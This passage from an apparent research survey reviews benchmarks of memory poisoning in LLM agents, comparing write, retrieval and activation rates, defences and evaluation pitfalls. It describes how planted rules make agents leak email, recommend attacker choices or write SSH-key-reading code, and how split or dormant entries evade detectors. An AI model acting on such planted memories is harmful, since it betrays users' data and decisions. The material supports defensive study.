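To do harm in a later session, a planted entry has to be written to memory, stay there, return to the context window and change what the agent does. A single success rate doesn't show at which of these steps the failed attacks stopped. An agent that refuses to save a hostile rule can get the same score as one that saves the rule but happens not to retrieve it, even though the second agent still has the rule in its memory.

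Xie and colleagues therefore count four quantities. N is the number of valid attempts, N_W the number in which the agent wrote the entry, N_I the number in which the entry then entered a later session's context, and N_A the number in which the agent finally did what the attacker wanted. Their rates are

write success = N_W / N

incorporation = N_I / N_W

activation = N_A / N_I

end-to-end attack success = N_A / N = write success × incorporation × activation

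Each rate after the first covers only the attempts that passed the previous stage, so an attack can have a 100% activation rate even if few attempts reach the activation stage.

XSPI-Bench has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. Xie and colleagues ran each case three times with an agent modelled on OpenClaw, using five different language models.

| Model and area | Write success | Incorporation | Activation | End to end, in the later session |
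|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, shopping | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shopping | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average over all models and areas | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

The end-to-end rates of GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B are only about six points apart. But GLM-5.1 usually failed to store the entry and always acted on it once it came back, whereas Llama-3.1-8B stored almost everything and usually didn't act on it. A filter on memory writes would have much more left to do for Llama. (The averages in the bottom row don't multiply to exactly 41.9%, because the average of several products is generally different from the product of the averages.)

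Xie and colleagues also classified the failures. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of failed writes. When a stored entry didn't re-enter the context, 79.4% of the time it was because the agent never searched its memory. All entries in files that the system always loads re-entered the context, as did about half of those that depended on a search. Of the entries that re-entered the context but had no effect, 52.7% failed because the agent kept to its existing criteria for the decision.

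End-to-end success varied widely with the attacker's goal, averaging 73.6% for planted facts, 35.5% for changes to the agent's actions and 6.8% for changes to its preferences. Xie and colleagues explain this by how much authority the stored text needs. An agent can accept a false fact as background information, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. The explanation fits their failure counts, though they didn't test it separately.

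XSPI-Bench has no separate survival rate, because nothing happens between its two sessions that could erase a memory entry. Wang and colleagues measured survival in a side experiment with Claude Code, running two or four unrelated business sessions after the exposure and saving a copy of memory at each point. With GPT-5 as the model, the planted rule was in memory in 60 of 120 cases at the start and 52 after four sessions. The number of cases in which the agent followed the rule fell from 42 to 36. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of cases with the rule in memory fell from 48 to 40, and the number in which the agent followed it fell from 30 to 24. Three cases with each model went the other way, from unaffected to affected, as the gap grew. Four sessions is still a short gap, since a working agent may keep its notes through dozens.

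Leong's harmless sessions were a weaker test of whether the planted rule would survive than intended. A reset cleared the calendar and search data before each run, so every calendar and search request came back empty and the sessions added little new material to compete with the rule.

### MemHarmBench and normal-looking results

In MemHarmBench, a successful attack changes one decision in an otherwise legitimate task. One case involves an expense report. In the exposure session, the agent reads an imported file containing a convention for where to send the reimbursement. In the trigger session, the user asks for a summary of the expense, and Wang and colleagues check whether the summary names the attacker's destination. No payment is made, so the benchmark measures redirected decisions, not financial loss.

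The benchmark combines 24 attack templates with 12 work settings to produce 288 cases. Of these, 192 use indirect prompt injection and 96 give the hostile instruction directly, as if from a low-privilege colleague. Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and repeated the full set three times. In the indirect cases where the agent had retained the planted rule, it followed the rule in 59.38% to 76.39% of later decisions, depending on the agent and model.

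Two combinations of agent and model again reached the same total in different ways. Claude Code with GPT-5 retained the rule in 528 of 576 indirect exposures and followed it in 62.5% of those (the adoption rate). OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash retained it in only 432 but followed it in 76.4% of those. Each combination ended with 330 redirected decisions, or 57.3% of all exposures. Comparing only their adoption rates would make Claude Code look considerably safer than OpenClaw.

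Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent completed the user's task and whether its work showed anomalies, such as going in circles or contradicting itself. Averaged over the four combinations, in 55.71% of eligible indirect episodes the attack redirected the agent's decision, but the agent still completed the task with no visible anomaly. Monitoring for crashes or unfinished work would miss most of the successful attacks. The anomaly score covers only how the agent worked, so a user who knew the right reimbursement account might still spot the wrong one in the result.

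The retention figures are probably high for everyday use. The exposure task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if the memory check finds nothing, the agent gets one follow-up request in the same session. An agent that came across the same file while doing something else might save it less often. The explicit request may also help explain why MemHarmBench and XSPI-Bench report such different success rates. Retained rules that changed the order of a ranking succeeded 53.03% of the time in MemHarmBench, whereas preference attacks in XSPI-Bench succeeded only 6.8% of the time from start to finish. Differences in retention can't explain a gap that large, because agents in MemHarmBench retained most such rules. A convention that the user has asked the agent to adopt may influence it more than an unexplained preference, but the models and tasks also differ.

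A smaller experiment suggests that the memory check misses some retained rules. Wang and colleagues put hostile text into images on web pages and ran the trigger session whether or not they found the rule in memory. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the attacker's option in 40.0% of these cases, including 6 of the 114 in which the check had found no rule. It also chose that option in 2.5% of cases with clean images, so some of those six may be due to chance. A test that runs the trigger session only after finding the rule in memory, as the main study did, can't detect such cases.

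### MPBench's six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues designed a benchmark, MPBench, around their four write channels, with 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that can also write its own skills. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between them come mainly from how they handle memory.

Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of cases in which the hostile instruction, or a paraphrase of it, enters memory in the first session. They separately report the share of these successful writes that affect a later session. In the table, these rates are labeled "written" and "later effect".

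| Attack class | How it gets into memory | OpenClaw: written / later effect | HERMES: written / later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | External content tells the agent to remember something | 18.25% / 44.23% | 42.67% / 86.33% |
| Conditional command | The instruction waits for a common reply from the user | 67.89% / 13.79% | 76.00% / 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | Repetition makes a claim look important when the agent summarises | 45.10% / 11.31% | 85.17% / 69.86% |
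| Fact injection | A false statement looks like useful knowledge | 8.33% / 5.93% | 64.50% / 42.12% |
| False precedent | A made-up record describes a past success | 31.67% / 11.72% | 73.33% / 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | A hostile step becomes part of a saved procedure | Not applicable | 58.33% / 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% / 17.40% | 66.67% / 64.70% |

The ranking of the attacks depends on which rate one uses. On OpenClaw, conditional commands, the technique Rehberger used against Gemini, entered memory nearly four times as often as explicit commands, but explicit commands had an effect more often once stored. Multiplying the two rates gives similar results for the whole attack, about 9% for conditional commands and 8% for explicit ones.

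HERMES was more vulnerable than OpenClaw in every class of attack. It saves material more freely, and it starts compacting its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile text can easily reach. It also places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve its memory. The features that help HERMES recall useful information also make it recall planted information. The difference is clearest for fact injection, where false statements entered HERMES's memory in 64.50% of cases and OpenClaw's in 8.33%.

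Dash and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show how much the outcome would change with another. In some areas, including email and web browsing, they also gave the agent the hostile content in a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the content with a tool and would usually get no such warning, so write rates in deployment could be higher.

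### How a safe-looking score can be wrong

Several results in Leong's experiments on commercial models looked reassuring until a change in the setup reversed them. The main set of experiments, from October 2026, covers 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 10 runs for most models. Seven models leaked email to the attacker in at least nine of their ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs.

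GPT-5.4 stored the forwarding rule in all 40 of its runs. It appeared to be among the safe models because it never sent anything to the attacker, but it sent no email to anyone. The trigger request asked only for a draft and gave no project news to put in it. In most runs, GPT-5.4 drafted a template and said that the week's updates were missing. In 39 of the 40 runs, its final text named the attacker's address as part of an applicable rule.

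Leong then supplied three project updates and asked the agent to draft and send the email. GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, each time adding the attacker as a recipient alongside the legitimate one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also leaked nothing in 40 runs, leaked in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. GPT-5.1 leaked every time, as it had under the original request. The new request both supplied content and asked the agent to send the email, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Leong also wrote the new request after seeing the earlier results. But the experiment does show that the absence of leaks under the original request was not evidence that the models would reject the rule.

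The wording of the stored entry helped predict whether a run leaked. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory leaked. None of the other 23 did; their memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the address. Leong didn't assign the wording at random, so whatever made a model store a cautious note may also have made it act cautiously.

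An earlier test was misleading simply because its document store was empty. Leong screened 21 commercial models and found no leaks in 210 runs, but the agents had nothing hostile to find, so the test only measured whether they would call the save tool when asked. With the forged memo in the store, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant leaked in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs. From this, Leong derived the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion, under which a test of memory poisoning is valid only if the agent can retrieve the malicious document through the same channel it would use in a real attack.

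Even with the memo in place, a programming error hid most of the leaks. The code that connected the models to memory passed its arguments in the wrong positions. It saved only a short label and discarded the rule, so an agent that looked up the rule got back the label. Leong had concluded from these data that commercial models often store a hostile rule but rarely act on it. After the fix, GPT-5.1 leaked in 10 of 10 runs. When Leong put the error back into the same script on the same day, the model leaked in none. Leong collected new results for all 29 models and withdrew the earlier conclusion.

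These mistakes all made agents look safer than they were, so they are hard to notice. A tester is likely to investigate an unexpected leak, but a missing document, a broken save or a task with no reason to send email produces the same score of zero as a secure agent. The 2026 version's separate record of what memory contained after the exposure session would have revealed both the empty store and the faulty code. It wouldn't have revealed the problem with the draft request, because in that case the rule was in memory and the agent could read it.

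### Comparing defences

Leong also compared six defences on nine open-weight models, with 40 runs for each combination of model and defence. Leong chose models that had stored the rule and leaked in an earlier screening, so the comparison covers only vulnerable models. The total was 5,040 runs, including those with no defence and the controls with no attack. On the seven models whose results Leong could reproduce, five of the defences left the leak rate at 100%.

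Two of these, called Minimiser and Sanitiser, inspect the user's request. The request in the exposure session was harmless, and the forged memo arrived afterwards, when the agent searched the document store. The attack never passed through the filters, so a better classifier in the same position wouldn't have helped. Two other defences, one using a classifier built from 60 examples and the other a small language model, inspected the retrieved documents but didn't flag the memo. Three much larger models, given the documents on their own, each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and didn't flag any harmless documents. This suggests that the small detectors were the problem, but Leong used the same memo every time and didn't try the larger models as a working defence. The last of the five defences added security rules to the system prompt, but the seven models didn't follow them.

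The sixth defence, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that retrieves the contents of stored entries. It reduced the leak rate to zero on the seven models. In a separate experiment on a cloud service, three models that couldn't retrieve their stored copy of the rule found the memo again in the document store. Mistral Large 3 leaked in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. A test that removed the attack content before the trigger session, as MemHarmBench does, couldn't have revealed this weakness. Removing the tool may also make an agent less useful, but Leong measured usefulness only on a task that needed no memory.

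Detectors that do receive hostile text can still miss it. Xie and colleagues ran four open-source detectors on the text in both sessions. The best caught 14.8% of attacks in the exposure session and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared. Dash and colleagues had better results with PromptArmor, an injection detector based on a large language model. It caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained an instruction or repeated claim, but only 42.50% of those disguised as ordinary facts, past experience or procedures.

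A drop in the leak rate isn't always due to the defence. Leong tested another filter, which removes suspicious addresses from memory entries as the agent recalls them. On one version of the model GLM-4.7-Flash, the rate fell from 100% to zero. But the agent had saved one entry instead of four in the exposure session, before the filter had anything to do, so something else in the setup had changed its behaviour. Without a defence, another model leaked in every run, then in none after Leong restarted the machine.

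Leong's Defence Attribution Validity Criterion addresses both problems. The criterion for attributing an effect to a defence is met only if the undefended agent is vulnerable again in a separate environment, and if the defended and undefended agents show no systematic difference in the sessions before the defence takes effect. The second condition is especially useful in multi-session tests, because an early difference can change what the agent stores and so affect every later session.

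### Rules and model judges as oracles

The choice of oracle, whether a fixed rule or a model judge, can change the result for the same agent behaviour. In Leong's data on whether models stored the attack, GPT-5.6 Luna called the save tool in all ten runs. An oracle that checks for the call would count ten successful attacks, while one that searches the saved text for the attacker's address would count none. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the address in four runs, but each time as part of a security warning, so the address search would count four successes even though the model had recognised the attack.

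Fixed rules work well for scoring actions. A program can check whether the agent sent an email to a particular address, and it will give the same answer every time. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, uses such checks for tool calls and sent emails. Rules can still produce false alarms. In one of Leong's side experiments, 46 of 548 apparent leaks mentioned the attacker's address only in the body of an email, so nothing was sent to it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes false alarms from searches that match common words in harmless explanations. Rules can also miss successful attacks. *Beyond Instruction Override* treats a check that crashes as false, so a crash in the check for attack success would count in the agent's favour.

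Memory is harder to check by rule because agents paraphrase what they store. Dash and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge whether a saved entry means the same as the planted instruction, and Xie and colleagues use one where a fixed rule can't decide. Xie and colleagues compared a sample of their model's verdicts with human ones and found over 98% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This agreement supports using that judge on those cases, but it isn't evidence that the judge would be reliable on a different question.

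Judges do much worse, for example, at noticing that an agent has wrongly claimed to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models with tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This weakness could affect MemHarmBench's figure of 55.71%, which depends on GPT-5's judgement of whether the agent completed its task. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 specific criteria and the saved deliverables, which should make the judgement easier, but they don't report how often its judgements of task completion matched those of human reviewers.

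An attack can also work on the judge model that is supposed to detect it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple injected command changed the verdict of one small judge model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in 60.1% of trials. Memory tests are vulnerable to this because the judge must read both the stored entry and the attacker's instruction to compare them.

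Benchmarks differ in how much they show the judge. *Beyond Instruction Override* gives it a single extracted field, such as the body of one email, and a yes-or-no question, then takes the majority of three answers. This limits how much hostile text the judge reads, but it also hides how the agent reached the result. *LivePI* (2026) provides the full record of the run and evidence from fixed checks, and instructs the judge not to count an attack as successful just because the injected text appears somewhere. That instruction matters in memory tests because the planted text may well return to the context without having any effect.

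Scoring also needs a rule for unclear cases. *ASPI* (2026), which studies agents that ask clarifying questions, uses fixed checks wherever they apply and counts an attack as successful only with concrete evidence that the agent carried out part of it. This prevents a suspicious phrase from inflating the attack success rate. But it also gives a better security score to an agent whose behaviour is hard to interpret, so the number of unclear cases is worth reporting alongside the rate.

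## Delay, order and accumulation over many sessions

In the tests described so far, at most four sessions separated the planting of hostile content from the request meant to activate it. An agent in daily use may run that many in a morning. By the time a suitable request arrives, the planted entry may sit among hundreds of others, the agent may already have acted on it and saved the result, and a second attack may have reached the same memory. In several experiments from 2026 that used longer or more varied histories, planted content did not simply fade with time.

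### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid text in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to try to make assistants save a fabricated memory about the user. They tested 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 conversational cases, the goal concerned how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and in 200 tool cases, it concerned what the assistant does with its tools. When the model itself called a memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved the planted memory in 99.8% of the conversational cases and 91.5% of the tool cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 64.2% and 6.5%. When a separate program watched the conversation and chose what to save, the rates for GPT-5.5 fell to 75.0% and 46.5%.

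These figures are for a strong attack. A simpler one from earlier work, which placed the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded in only 4.2% of conversational cases on GPT-5.5. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose those attempts from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable but can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

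The later session was a new conversation without the document. Half of the new requests were about the same topic as the planted memory, and the rest were not. The table gives the range over six models.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational goals: system retrieved the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversational goals: assistant used it once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
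| Tool goals: system retrieved the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Tool goals: assistant used it once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

They measured these stages separately from storage because some models, such as Sonnet 4.6, saved too few of the memories to give a usable sample. When they combined all the stages and the later session's request was related, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of tool cases. With an unrelated request, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversational cases and 5% of tool cases.

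A tester who picks an arbitrary follow-up request could therefore record a rate near zero for an assistant that gives the attacker's answer to most requests on the targeted topic. Real users ask both related and unrelated questions, so the rate for related requests doesn't measure harm in daily use either. To estimate that, the tester would need to know how often the topic comes up.

### A hundred harmless sessions

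*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) varied the delay between planting an instruction in an email assistant's memory and triggering it, with up to 100 harmless sessions in between. The attacker sends one crafted email, and the agent reads it and saves the instruction. Nothing happens until the user brings up a sensitive matter: money, health, tax, a legal case or identity documents. The agent then emails the user's message to the attacker.

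The experimenters compared four kinds of memory. The first is an explicit list that the agent updates itself, the second is Mem0, and the third cuts past conversations into chunks and searches them. The fourth is a sliding window, which carries the whole history into each new session and drops the oldest text only when the model's context is full.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded about as often after 100 harmless sessions as it did straight after the email. The table gives success rates without a defence, measured in the session with the sensitive request, which followed 100 harmless sessions.

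| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable chunks | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The GPT-5 figures are probably too low, because Das and colleagues reused attacks developed against GPT-5-mini instead of adapting them to the larger model. The samples are also small. Each of the five topics had four unseen test conversations, so one case changes a rate by five percentage points.

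The attack's success rate rose and fell irregularly as the delay grew. To find out why, the experimenters kept the delay at 100 sessions and shuffled the same harmless sessions into 20 random orders. The standard deviation of the success rate across these orders was 43% for the searchable chunks and 33% for the sliding window. With the sliding window, the attack always worked in 14 of the 20 orders and worked much less often in the other six. Das and colleagues conclude that the order of the harmless sessions explains more of the variation than the model's randomness does. A tester who reuses one long history for every test could therefore get a low or a high success rate depending on the order of its sessions.

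Their defences against this delayed attack also limited what the agent could do. One rule blocks all writing to memory in any session that reads the inbox. It cut success at session 100 to between 0% and 5%, but the agent could no longer remember anything it had learned from an email. A stricter rule labels such memories and blocks outgoing email in any session that has loaded one or has read the inbox. It cut the success rate to zero in every case, but the agent could no longer read a message and reply to it. Limiting each memory to 80 characters was less disruptive, but with Gemini and the explicit list the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, the same as with no defence.

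### What happens in every later session

Das and colleagues measured success at one moment, when the user raised the attacker's chosen topic. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues checked for success in every session after the attack was planted. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that share one memory. Ninety-three stay within one area of work (office tasks, travel, banking or Slack) and run for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four areas and run for 5 to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 repeat the mixed series after a long history of harmless conversations.

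The experimenters ran the trajectories with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, which links short facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from. The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker's text appeared once, at the end of a tool's output, normally in the first task session. The attacker might, for example, want the agent to make a small payment or recommend a particular hotel.

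They use two measures of success in later sessions. Let T be the number of sessions in a run, t₀ the session in which the attacker's text appears, and zₜ equal 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted in session t and 0 otherwise. Then

behavioural reach = share of runs in which zₜ = 1 for at least one t > t₀

task-level reach = Σ zₜ / Σ (T − t₀), where the upper sum covers every session after t₀ in every run, and the lower sum counts each run once

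Suppose a run has ten sessions, the attacker's text appears in the first, and the attack works in three of the other nine. The run counts as one affected run for behavioural reach, and as three affected tasks out of nine for task-level reach.

The next table compares success in the insertion session with behavioural reach on the single-area trajectories. The strengthened payloads are the attacker's text after an automated process improved it for each memory system.

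| Memory system | Plain: insertion session | Plain: any later session | Strengthened: insertion session | Strengthened: any later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27% | 45.70% | 19.35% | 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 23.12% | 24.73% | 4.30% | 30.11% |
| Letta | 24.19% | 16.67% | 25.81% | 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 20.97% | 14.52% | 9.68% | 39.78% |
| Memora | 23.12% | 38.71% | 24.73% | 66.67% |

With strengthened payloads on A-MEM, the attack took effect in the insertion session in 19.35% of runs and later in 70.97%. With plain payloads on Letta, the rates were 24.19% and 16.67%. A test that stops after the insertion session can therefore understate or overstate the later effect, and no fixed correction would account for both cases. The rates also depend on the model. When Yang and colleagues used the same strengthened payloads against GPT-5.4-mini, the rates on Graphiti were 50.54% in the insertion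 session and 2.15% later, while on Memora they were 72.04% and 84.95%.

Part of the difference arises because the attack has one chance in the insertion session and between 2 and 34 in the rest of a single-area run. Task-level reach removes this advantage. With plain payloads, it was below the insertion-session rate on all five systems (21.02% against 25.27% on A-MEM, for example), so an average later task was safer than the session in which the agent read the attacker's text.

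Strengthened payloads raised task-level reach to 44.01% on A-MEM and 46.26% on Letta. Success in the insertion session fell on three of the five systems while every later rate rose, possibly because the selection process had favoured payloads that affected later tasks. A test that covers only the first session can underestimate an attacker who targets only later ones.

### Persistence and propagation

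With plain payloads, four of the five systems stored some version of the attacker's text in more than 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, keeps only extracted facts and did so in 60.75%. Retrieval varied much more. A-MEM retrieved hostile content in 89.84% of later sessions, and Graphiti in only 33.43%. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short statements about how things are related. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the record contained the attacker's text word for word, but the statements returned by the search did not include it.

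Retrieval can also be indirect. In one Memora run, the search selected a harmless fact that was linked to the poisoned record. Memora followed the link and supplied both to the agent. A check of only the top search results would have missed the hostile text, because the search had not selected the poisoned record.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways planted content can last. They compare copies of memory from before and after the insertion session and mark the entries that now contain hostile content. If a later session retrieves one of these original entries, they count it as persistence. If it retrieves hostile content from an entry that the system wrote or rewrote afterwards, they count it as propagation. For example, an agent might retrieve an instruction to make a payment, follow it, and save a record of the session that also contains the instruction.

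With plain payloads on A-MEM, 60.28% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved only original entries, 8.01% retrieved only later ones, and 31.71% retrieved both. With strengthened payloads, the shares were 37.16%, 13.29% and 49.55%. On Letta, the share that retrieved only later entries stayed below 2% with either type of payload, but the share that retrieved both kinds of entry rose from 20.98% with plain payloads to 52.93% with strengthened ones.

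Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement, so the agent follows it more readily. The figures fit this explanation, but the causation may also run the other way, because an agent that carries out an instruction more often will write more records of having done so. Either way, deleting the original entry late in a run may leave behind copies that still work.

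### Distance and competition from other memories

In the mixed trajectories, task-level reach fell on A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora between the first ten sessions after insertion and sessions 31 onward, but stayed at about 15% on Letta. Letta includes a block of core memory in the model's context in every session, whatever the request, so hostile text in that block reaches the model without having to match a search.

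Das and colleagues found no such decline over 100 sessions. The most likely reason is that their last request always concerned the topic the attacker had chosen, whereas MemoryDojo averages over whatever tasks come next. As the store grows, an entry that closely matches one topic can keep turning up in searches for that topic, even if it drops out of searches it matched only loosely. The two experiments also used different agents and payloads, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct.

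In MemoryDojo, a task's topic clearly affects whether an attack reaches it. On A-MEM, task-level reach in the mixed trajectories was 22.34% for tasks in the same area as the attacker's goal and 3.54% for tasks in other areas. Retrieval explains little of this gap, since hostile content was retrieved in 81.97% of tasks in the same area and 66.00% of tasks in other areas. In those other areas, the model usually had the instruction in its context but didn't act on it. In Hidden in Memory, by contrast, unrelated requests seldom retrieved the planted memory.

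Most tests begin with an empty memory, partly because every session of history requires model calls. To see what difference an empty memory makes, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with recorded conversations between users and assistants before the mixed tasks began. These averaged 48.2 sessions and about 500 messages per trajectory. They tested each memory system on 31 trajectories with each of four attacker goals, for a total of 124 runs per system.

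| Memory system | Runs affected later, empty start | Runs affected later, after harmless history | Later sessions that retrieved hostile content, empty start | The same, after harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46.77% | 31.45% | 69.99% | 37.98% |
| Graphiti | 25.00% | 12.90% | 13.17% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 37.90% | 0% | 55.66% | 7.94% |
| Mem0 | 32.26% | 21.77% | 38.02% | 19.38% |
| Memora | 60.48% | 45.16% | 74.42% | 44.18% |

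The harmless history weakened the attack on every system. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence against memory poisoning, cites an earlier study that found the same effect. The size of the effect differed so much between systems that it changed their ranking. With an empty start, Letta had the highest task-level reach of the five, at 14.29%. After the harmless history, it was the only system on which the attack never worked later, although the attacker's text still entered its memory in 95.97% of runs. Yang and colleagues think that the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core block, so the hostile text usually ended up in a part of memory that the agent saw only after a successful search. A full memory isn't a defence in itself, since 45.16% of runs on Memora were still affected.

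Planting the text later in a run also affected different systems differently. When Yang and colleagues moved the strengthened payload from the first session to the middle of the single-area trajectories, task-level reach dropped from 46.26% to 6.65% on Letta but rose from 21.02% to 25.00% on Mem0. A test that starts from an empty memory is therefore a poor guide to how Letta behaves later, but a fairly good guide for Mem0.

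Poisoning also damaged some agents' memory of the harmless history, which attack success doesn't measure. At the end of each of these runs, the experimenters asked a question about that history. Agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 answered it less accurately when the run had included an attack.

### Repeated and combined attacks

An attack can also leave traces that change the outcome of the next one. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and on Codex, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They started with the hostile rule already in a workspace file, so their rates don't reflect how hard it is to get it there. Each sequence has a probe session, a harmless session on another subject and a second probe session, and the files carry over from each session to the next. They ran only ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

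One hostile rule makes the agent write new program files containing code that reads the user's private SSH key. Another makes it install an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities. The third makes it recommend a particular credit card. The table shows success in the first and second probes when both test the same rule.

| Model | Key-reading code | Vulnerable package | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
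| Haiku 4.5 | 60%, then 100% | 80%, then 10% | 10%, then 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0%, then 0% | 70%, then 90% | 0%, then 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 40%, then 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, then 0% | 80%, then 10% | 100%, then 90% |

Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% came from its own earlier work. In the first probe it wrote the key-reading code into a project file. In the second it found that file and treated writing such code again as less suspicious. This resembles propagation in MemoryDojo, except that the copy was in the project, not the instruction file. Deleting the hostile rule between the two probes would have left the copy in place.

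The success rates in the table fell for different reasons. Haiku mostly stopped installing the vulnerable package because it was already installed, so the attacker had lost nothing. GPT-5.2 stopped writing the key-reading code, and the rule was gone from the file by the end of each of the ten sequences. A tester who recorded only the second success rate would count both the completed attack and the repair as improvements.

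With ten trials, a change of one or two successes means little. The same key-reading rule succeeded on Haiku 60% of the time here but 80% of the time in a separate single-probe experiment with the same task. The rise to 100% is more believable than it would be from the numbers alone, because the copied code provides a mechanism.

The order of different attacks also mattered. When the package attack came before the key-reading attack, it succeeded in 70% of trials on Opus and 50% on GPT-5.5. When it came after the key-reading attack, it failed in every trial on both models. When it came after the credit card attack, it still succeeded in 70% of trials on Opus and 30% on GPT-5.5.

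Gadgil and colleagues suggest that resisting the blatant key-reading rule made the models more suspicious of the subtler one. Since each session begins with a fresh conversation, that suspicion would have to come from the files. On Opus, both rules were still in place at the end of all ten sequences, so the blatant rule may have made the model suspicious again in the second probe. GPT-5.5 often deleted the key-reading rule and wrote a security rule in the same file, which later sessions would load. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but it does show that when a test suite runs several attacks on one memory, changing their order can change the score.

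In the sequences with two different attacks, attacks on Opus had the lowest average success rate, 18.3%, but both hostile rules were still in the files at the end of 93.3% of the sequences. In the credit card case, Opus typically identified the rule as a likely injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. This caution is reasonable because the files belong to the user, who may have written the strange rule. But if the user doesn't reply, the rule stays in the files for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Attacks on GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher success rate, 22.5%, but it left both rules in place in only 23.3% of sequences.

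The attack success rate also misses cases in which an agent makes a hostile rule more prominent. When the package rule was tested alone, GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable package, so the attack success rate was 0%. But the model didn't recognise the instruction as hostile, and in one case it moved the instruction from a referenced file into AGENTS.md, which is loaded automatically.

### Attacks in harmless-looking parts

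An attacker can also divide a hostile message among several entries, none of which looks dangerous alone. One entry might state that a company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer server's address. The address is actually the attacker's, and the agent has reason to use it only when it combines all three entries. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares such split attacks with simpler ones in a benchmark of 1,227 cases. (A different paper from May 2026, also titled *MemPoison*, presents an attack on systems that filter and rewrite what they store.)

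Gao and colleagues tested ten models with three kinds of memory. The table shows the average share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer to the later request. A dormant entry is one that matters only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Split attack | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
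| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Retrieval that favours reliable sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check stopped about nine tenths of the single-entry attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but little more than half of such split attacks. A check that examines each entry as it arrives can't detect a meaning that arises only when entries are combined. Favouring reliable sources during retrieval did almost nothing against single-entry attacks but worked well against split attacks, probably because a split attack fails if the search leaves out any necessary part. Under defences that check entries before saving them, the agent saved all the parts but didn't retrieve them together in 38.59% of split cases. When it did retrieve them together, it gave the attacker's answer 83.6% of the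 time.

To test whether the combination was responsible, Gao and colleagues removed entries from the retrieved set and ran the request again. Let r be the agent's original response, r₋ᵢ its response without entry i, and d a measure of how much two responses differ. The influence of one entry is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

and the interaction between two entries is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

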